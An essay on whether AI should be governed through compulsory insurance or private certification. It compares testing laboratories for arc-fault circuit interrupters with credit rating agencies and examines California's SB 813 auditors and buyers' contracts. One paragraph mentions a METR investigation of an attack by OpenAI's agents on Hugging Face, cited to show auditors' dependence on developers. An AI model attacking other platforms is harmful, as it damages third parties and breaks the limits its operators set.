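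The 1999 edition of the electrical code required arc-fault circuit interrupters for bedroom circuits in new homes, starting in January 2002. The American National Standards Institute's case study *Stopping Fires before They Start* reports that the 2008 edition extended the requirement to living rooms, hallways and other areas. Insurers no longer paid for the laboratory, but they still contributed evidence. *Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupters* (Dini, 2001) reports that supporters of the requirement used fire data from a major home insurer.

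Manufacturers wrote the first draft of a standard for arc-fault circuit interrupters, which the code then required builders to buy. Some of the device's supporters therefore had a commercial interest, as did its opponents, but this doesn't mean that the device was unnecessary. *Arc-Fault Circuit Interrupters* (2017), a paper from the home builders' association NAHB, argues that the code applied mainly to new homes, although most of the danger was in old ones. It cites a 1987 CPSC study that found that 85% of electrical fires occurred in homes more than 20 years old. Some manufacturers' representatives had also opposed the requirement in 1998.

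National fire figures cannot settle the argument. Trout and colleagues point to the 27% fall in fires involving electrical failure between 1996 and 2019. But NFPA's *Home Electrical Distribution or Lighting Fires* (2008) shows that fires from wiring, lamps and similar equipment had fallen by about a third from 1980 to 1998, before the requirement. The country then introduced a new system for reporting fires, and the estimates levelled off at about half their late-1990s level. The drop was so sudden that it probably owes more to the new system than to safer homes.

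A rough calculation also suggests that the devices explain only a small part of the 27%. By 2019 the requirement had applied mainly to homes less than 18 years old, built since 2002. If the pattern in the 1987 study still held, such homes had at most 15% of electrical fires. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate by CPSC engineers that the devices could prevent half or more of electrical fires. Preventing half of the fires in those newer homes would have cut the national total by about 7.5%. The real effect would be smaller because the code covered only bedrooms at first and some states were slow to adopt new editions, though devices in older homes would add something to it.

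More recent figures use the same reporting system, so they are easier to compare. Campbell (2022), in *Home Fires Caused by Electrical Distribution and Lighting Equipment*, gives an average of 32,620 home fires a year from 2015 to 2019. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reports an average of more than 31,000 from 2019 to 2023. The change is small, but American homes last for decades, so even an excellent device for new homes would reduce the total slowly. A better test would compare fires in similar homes built just before and just after a state adopted the requirement.

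### Why did required labels do less harm?

There is much less evidence on required labels than on ratings, so part of the reason to think labels did less harm is that nothing like the 2008 crash has happened. The permit problem does exist for electrical goods. A builder who will sell the house next month may care only that a breaker has the label, while the family that buys the house bears the risk of fire.

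Published pass criteria help because outsiders can repeat the tests, as CPSC staff did with the interrupters. But publication is not enough, since arrangers of mortgage securities knew the rating agencies' methods well enough to design deals around them. It is harder to design a bad interrupter that passes, provided the tests closely resemble real arcs and the manufacturer doesn't cheat.

Recognised laboratories also largely test to the same standards. According to J. J. Keller's *Appendix A to §1910.7* (2025), OSHA assesses them using nationally accepted standards where possible. A manufacturer can look for a cheaper or faster laboratory, but a product that fails a shared standard at one should also fail it at the next. Rating agencies each set their own requirements for AAA, so an arranger could look for an agency that required less. This difference may explain why having 19 laboratories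 to choose from has caused less trouble than having three rating agencies.

Factory inspections add some protection, though inspectors missed Federal Pacific's cheating. Rating agencies also monitored bonds after rating them, and S&P's surveillance staff had more pessimistic figures long before the mass downgrades. A factory inspector can withhold labels before faulty goods reach customers, but a downgrade comes after investors have bought the bond, and it hurts them. If a rule forces them to sell, the downgrade does more damage, which gives the agency a reason to delay it.

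A regulator also needs to be able to do without any one checker. ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008) reports that OSHA ended its recognition of Applied Research Laboratories that February. Manufacturers could use other laboratories. The SEC could hardly have ended its recognition of Moody's or S&P without disrupting the bond market. Partnoy reports that SEC inspectors have found numerous failures at rating agencies since 2010, but that regulators impose little discipline and don't name the agencies responsible, so the findings can't damage those agencies' reputations.

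A faulty breaker is usually easier to trace to its maker than an investor's loss is to trace to a rating. The breaker has a brand and a label, and engineers can test others of the same model. A rating agency can blame the economy for the loss, and agencies have also argued in court that their ratings are protected speech. Even with breakers, though, the CPSC could not afford the research needed to decide how dangerous Federal Pacific's were.

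Shared, repeatable tests seem to be the best explanation for why testing laboratories did better than credit rating agencies. Like the laboratories, the rating agencies had published methods, continued monitoring and official recognition, yet they still failed badly.

### Requiring insurance or certificates for AI

#### Compulsory insurance

Trout wants the law to make the leading AI developers insure against specific catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer. This differs from requiring a rating because an insurer that approves a reckless developer could lose billions of dollars.

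A badly designed requirement could remove this advantage. Trout warns against making many AI businesses buy broad cover with limits of around $100 million and numerous exclusions. The policy would then be little more than a permit, because insurers would compete on price and wait to learn about the risks from claims, while the largest developers would use their own captive insurers.

To exclude weak insurers, Trout suggests requiring a high financial strength rating, such as an A from AM Best. That is reasonable, but it would make the law depend on a rating agency's judgment, which can be badly wrong, as investors in Ambac's guarantees learned.

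No American law seems to require this kind of cover yet. The most serious practical objection to requiring it is that insurers might refuse to sell it, which would let them decide whether AI development continues. Trout accepts that stopping development for lack of insurance would be bad, and so wants the government to be ready to force insurers into a joint pool. But that pool would have to set prices without any record of claims from AI catastrophes.

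Another worry is that a government relying on insurers may never develop its own expertise. Trout replies that private and public regulation can support each other, and cites insurers that lobbied for compulsory airbags. In that case, however, the government already had engineers who could judge the proposal.

#### Legal recognition of private standards

Courts can already consider industry standards when they decide whether a company was careful enough. Trout and colleagues expect that a certificate by itself will almost never settle a case under American law. They add that courts seem to prefer free, public frameworks, such as those from the federal standards agency NIST.

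Legislators could give certificates more force by making them a defence against lawsuits, or government departments could favour certified products when they buy AI. Trout and colleagues recommend recognising effective standards in official guidance or purchasing rules, but they warn that a law could lock in a standard that is premature, slow to change or easy to game.

Frequent revision does not fully solve this. AIUC-1 changes every quarter, while the electrical code gave builders about three years to prepare for arc-fault interrupters. A law that names one version of AIUC-1 would soon be out of date, but a law that accepts whatever version is current would let a private company that profits from certification change a legal test four times a year.

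#### California's verification organisations

An early version of California's Senate Bill 813 would have given certified developers a defence against certain civil claims, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The final law, signed on 9 September 2026, has no such defence. Instead, it makes an audit under a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

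The law creates a category of state-approved AI auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for approving them and procedures for suspending or removing them. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed the law on the same day as a companion law that sets up a state register of AI auditors.

| | Recognised testing laboratories | Recognised rating agencies | California's verification organisations |
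|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the pass mark? | Mostly shared standards, some written by Underwriters Laboratories | Each agency | Each applicant proposes its own methods; the state must also identify standards |
| Who pays? | Usually the manufacturer | Usually the issuer | The assessed company may pay, but the fee cannot depend on the result |
| Does the law require their approval? | Yes, for some workplace equipment | Many federal rules once did; some state rules still use ratings | No |
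| Can the government withdraw recognition? | Yes, and OSHA has done so | Yes, but removing a major agency would be disruptive | Yes, once the state writes the procedures |

Because the system is voluntary, it does not immediately create a permit problem, but it also lets the least careful developers stay out. Developers that take part can choose their auditor. If auditors use different tests, a developer could look for the easiest ones, as arrangers did with ratings. The state could prevent much of this by adopting shared tests before it approves anyone.

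The ban on fees that depend on the result is useful, but auditors may need other help from the companies they assess. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article posted by the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, discusses METR's investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. An auditor that can't afford to work without such help has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer.

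#### Buyers' contracts

Business customers can require checks before legislators do, and some already ask AI vendors for an audit before signing a contract, as Armilla's customer Accend found. According to Trout and colleagues, retailers and wholesale buyers of electrical appliances likewise treat the Underwriters Laboratories mark as a basic test. There seem to be no good figures on how many AI contracts now require a certificate or insurance.

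A buyer can drop a discredited certificate at the next renewal, which is much easier than repealing a law. It also has more reason to care about accuracy than a bank that wants to hold less capital, because the buyer suffers if the AI system fails. But the purchasing department that writes the contract may not be the one that deals with the failure. If the purchasing department mainly wants to show that it followed procedure, any recognised certificate will do, just as a first-tier rating from a smaller agency was enough for the funds that held Mercury's debt. A large buyer could instead specify the tests and scores it wants and repeat some of the tests itself. Smaller buyers will seldom have the staff for this and will probably have to rely on the certificate.
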